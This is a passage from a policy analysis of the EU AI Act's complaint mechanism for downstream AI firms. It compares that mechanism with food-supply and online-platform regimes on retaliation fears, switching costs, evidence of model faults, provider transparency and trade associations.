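Across the EU, authorities received 693 complaints from 2021 to 2024 and opened 3,984 cases on their own initiative. For 2023, the same evaluation shows 277 complaints in a table but 93 in a chart, so the total may be only 509. Either total is small for a sector with about ten million farms and companies. Some retailers take the small number of infringements found as a sign that unfair practices have largely disappeared. Farmers' associations disagree, and fear may still be keeping complaints down. If few firms complain to the AI Office, it will be just as hard to tell why.

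Informants can fear retaliation even when the law protects them well. In the UK, the Groceries Code Adjudicator oversees how 14 large retailers treat their suppliers. It must by law protect suppliers' anonymity and runs an anonymous reporting site, and the retailers have promised not to retaliate. In its 2026 survey, which had 2,689 responses, 60% of suppliers said they would report a problem to it, the highest share so far. Among the other 40%, the most common reason was that the retailer would find out and there would be consequences, given by 38% of them, or about 15% of all suppliers surveyed, according to the Adjudicator's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

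In the 2025 survey, 36% of suppliers were unsure whether they would report a problem and only 6% were unwilling, according to Food Manufacture's *Suppliers still hesitant to report retail issues, despite ‘no retaliation’ promise* (2025). Retailers' promises not to retaliate may not be enough to persuade reluctant suppliers. The Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026) cites follow-up interviews with 28 suppliers, which found a belief that the retailers' assurances were not working in practice.

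All these surveys measure fear of retaliation, not how often retaliation happens. Saying in a survey that one would report a problem is also much easier than reporting one.

### Businesses that depend on online platforms

A hotel that sells rooms through a booking site is more like the Porto firm, because it buys a service from a technology company and usually has to accept that company's standard terms. Regulation 2019/1150 requires online platforms to give such businesses clear terms, and all but small platforms must have an internal complaint system.

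In a 2022 survey cited in the European Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023), 11% of business users had complained through a platform's internal complaint system. Many of the other 89% probably had no problem to report. Of those that complained, about 43% said the platform had fully resolved the issue and 48% said it had partly resolved it. Firms that build on AI models may also go to the model provider first, and if it fixes the fault, they have little reason to complain to the AI Office. The Office then learns of the fault only if the provider reports it.

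Few businesses took a platform to court. The Commission found cases in only four countries, and it reports that business users fear retaliation and expect long, expensive proceedings. Most of the cases were about suspended accounts, and few were about missing information in a platform's terms. A business with a suspended account knows that something is wrong and has less to lose by suing.

Complaints to the AI Office may also come mainly from firms that have lost access to a model or moved to another one. But closing a customer's account does not in itself infringe Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, so these firms would need to allege something else.

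National authorities also received few complaints about platforms, and the Commission thinks this may be largely because businesses did not know their rights. Ireland's consumer authority gathered feedback from over 170 businesses in autumn 2022, according to ShelfLife's *CCPC publishes results of survey on Platform-to-Business regulations* (2023). The platform-to-business regulation had applied for two years, but 51% of the businesses did not know of it and only 4% knew it in detail, according to the CCPC's *P2B Survey Q4 2022* (2023). Firms that make AI products must follow the AI Act themselves, so they may be better informed, but their right to complain about a model provider is still very new.

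### What an AI firm risks by complaining

Unlike a food supplier that loses a supermarket, an AI firm that loses its model provider loses a component rather than sales, and it may be able to replace that component. If the Porto firm kept 300 test conversations and a dentist needed five minutes to check each answer, checking a new model would take 25 hours, or about three working days, plus the time to adjust the instructions. A firm that can switch within a week or two has less to fear than a grower with a perishable crop and one large customer.

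Switching is harder for a firm that has fine-tuned a rented model, because it usually cannot take the fine-tuned model to another provider. Switching may also be impractical if only one or two models are good enough for the product. Firms that run a downloaded model on their own computers are safest, since the provider cannot switch off their copy.

Easy switching also makes a complaint less likely, because a dissatisfied firm can leave without telling the AI Office why. A firm that wants to complain would be wise to switch first, since a complainant apparently need not be using the model it complains about. But after switching, its evidence may be old, and it may no longer be able to test the model further.

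The law protects food suppliers and businesses that use platforms better than it protects downstream AI providers. The food directive prohibits buyers from retaliating commercially against a supplier that complains, as the European Commission's *UTP survey of retailers/wholesalers* notes. Platforms normally have to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before they end its access. Article 89 contains neither protection. If the Porto firm's contract lets the model provider terminate without giving a reason, the firm could hardly prove that its complaint was the cause. The provider could also retaliate less visibly, for instance by slowing the firm's support or delaying its access to new models.

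On the other hand, a provider with thousands of customers gains little by punishing a small one, and would take a considerable risk by doing so while under investigation by the Commission.

A confidentiality clause could be another obstacle if it covers the provider's documents or messages. Such clauses often allow disclosures that the law requires, but a downstream complaint is voluntary. EU trade secrets law has an exception for people who reveal illegal activity to protect the public interest, but it is less clear that this exception would defeat a claim for breach of contract. A cautious firm might therefore send only its own test results.

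The AI Office promises complainants confidentiality but not anonymity. Farmers' representatives want anonymity for food suppliers because they consider confidentiality insufficient, according to FreshPlaza's *The relevance of combating unfair trading practices*. The European Commission points out that even if a tip-off is anonymous, a buyer with few suppliers may easily guess who sent it.

How easily a provider can identify a complainant depends partly on what the complaint is about. In 2022, Austria's competition authority received an anonymous tip-off about a letter in which a food retailer asked its suppliers to adjust their production. The authority investigated and found no breach. The retailer had written to several suppliers, so the letter alone would not have revealed who had reported it. A complaint that a model's documentation is missing could likewise come from any customer, but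 one that cites test results about Portuguese dental patients would point to one firm.

Food authorities can open cases themselves when suppliers are afraid to complain, a power the Commission considers crucial in its evaluation. They can also require a supplier to provide information, so the supplier can tell its buyer that it had no choice. The AI Office can open cases on its own initiative too, but it can request information only from model providers, so their customers cannot use the same excuse.

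### What customers can see of a model

Late payment is among the unfair practices that food suppliers report most often. It may also be one of the easiest to prove, because there is usually a record of when the buyer paid. For a downstream AI firm, the nearest equivalent is a document that the provider never sent. A change in a model's behaviour is harder to detect unless it is large.

In the Porto firm's tests, the share of answers that advised emergency care fell from 97% to 58%, a drop large enough to see clearly in a hundred runs of each version. If it had fallen only to 94%, the model would have missed twice as many emergencies as before (6% instead of 3%), but a hundred runs of each version could easily have failed to show the difference. The firm would have needed about 750 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test at the 5% level. If the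 provider had already withdrawn the old version, the firm could have made the comparison only with enough saved results from earlier runs.

Providers' publications do little to fill this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024. The two averages are hard to compare because the 2025 index had new indicators and new companies, but some companies had also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations for training, well below the systemic-risk threshold, but gave no figure in 2025.

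Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model's training data included the questions of a medical exam, a high score is poor evidence of how well it will answer a new patient's questions. A firm that chose the model for its score may blame its own instructions to the model when the product performs badly.

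Some suppliers keep their customers better informed than others. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to businesses generally did well, but the group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged only 36. Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies. Usage policies tell customers what they may do with a model but do not help them find faults in it.

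The index covers only public information, and Wan and colleagues completed it before the Commission could enforce the documentation duties. Providers may give customers more information privately, so the scores are better evidence of what a firm can learn before choosing a model than of what it knows afterwards.

### Trade associations

Only downstream providers have the right to complain under Article 89(2), so a trade association cannot normally use it for its members. The food directive allows associations to complain for their members, but in the 2024 supplier survey only 5% said an association had done so for them.

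The regulation on platforms lets associations go to court for business users if a member state has designated them. By October 2022, only Austria, Ireland and Spain had designated any, and one of the three later withdrew its notification. The European Commission found no relevant court cases in these countries. It says there were few designations partly because many associations represent both platforms and the businesses that use them. Some technology associations have the same problem. BSA, whose members include OpenAI, would find it awkward to help another member accuse OpenAI.

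An association of small AI firms could still collect its members' test results, remove the firms' names and send the results to the AI Office as ordinary information. This would make each firm harder to identify and show whether several had found the same fault, but it would give the firms no right to a hearing. If they wanted a hearing, the association could help several of them complain at the same time, so that the provider could not easily single out any one firm.

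### Complaints made for commercial advantage

A firm might also complain to slow down a rival, or threaten a complaint to get a refund. None of these surveys counts complaints made for such reasons. In the food sector, authorities found an infringement in about 31% of the investigations they closed from 2021 to 2024. This figure doesn't show how many complaints were abusive, because the authorities had opened most of the investigations themselves and an honest complaint can also turn out to be wrong. Most of the few court cases against platforms concerned suspended accounts. This suggests that businesses sue mainly when their own income is at stake, which is self-interested but not abusive.

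Self-interested complainants can be right, as Google's rivals were in the *Google Shopping* case. Their motive is mainly a reason to check how they chose their evidence. A company could run a thousand tests on a rival's model and send the AI Office only the twenty worst answers. The Office can ask for the full results and repeat some of the tests.

A firm must sign its complaint and explain which duty the provider has breached, which should deter some weak complaints. But the European Commission does not require supporting documents, so a firm can file a complaint with little proof. It would gain little directly, because a fine does not go to the complainant and the Commission cannot settle a dispute over an invoice. The threat of an investigation could still help the firm in negotiations. Article 101 provides no fine for a firm that exaggerates, although the provider might be able to sue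 the firm under national law.

The rule against anonymous complaints hinders small customers more than large rivals, which do not depend on the provider they accuse. The AI Office may therefore hear more from competitors than from firms like the one in Porto, which are closer to the people a faulty model harms. It could ask small customers whether they have noticed a fault that a competitor alleges, but the customers would be free not to answer.
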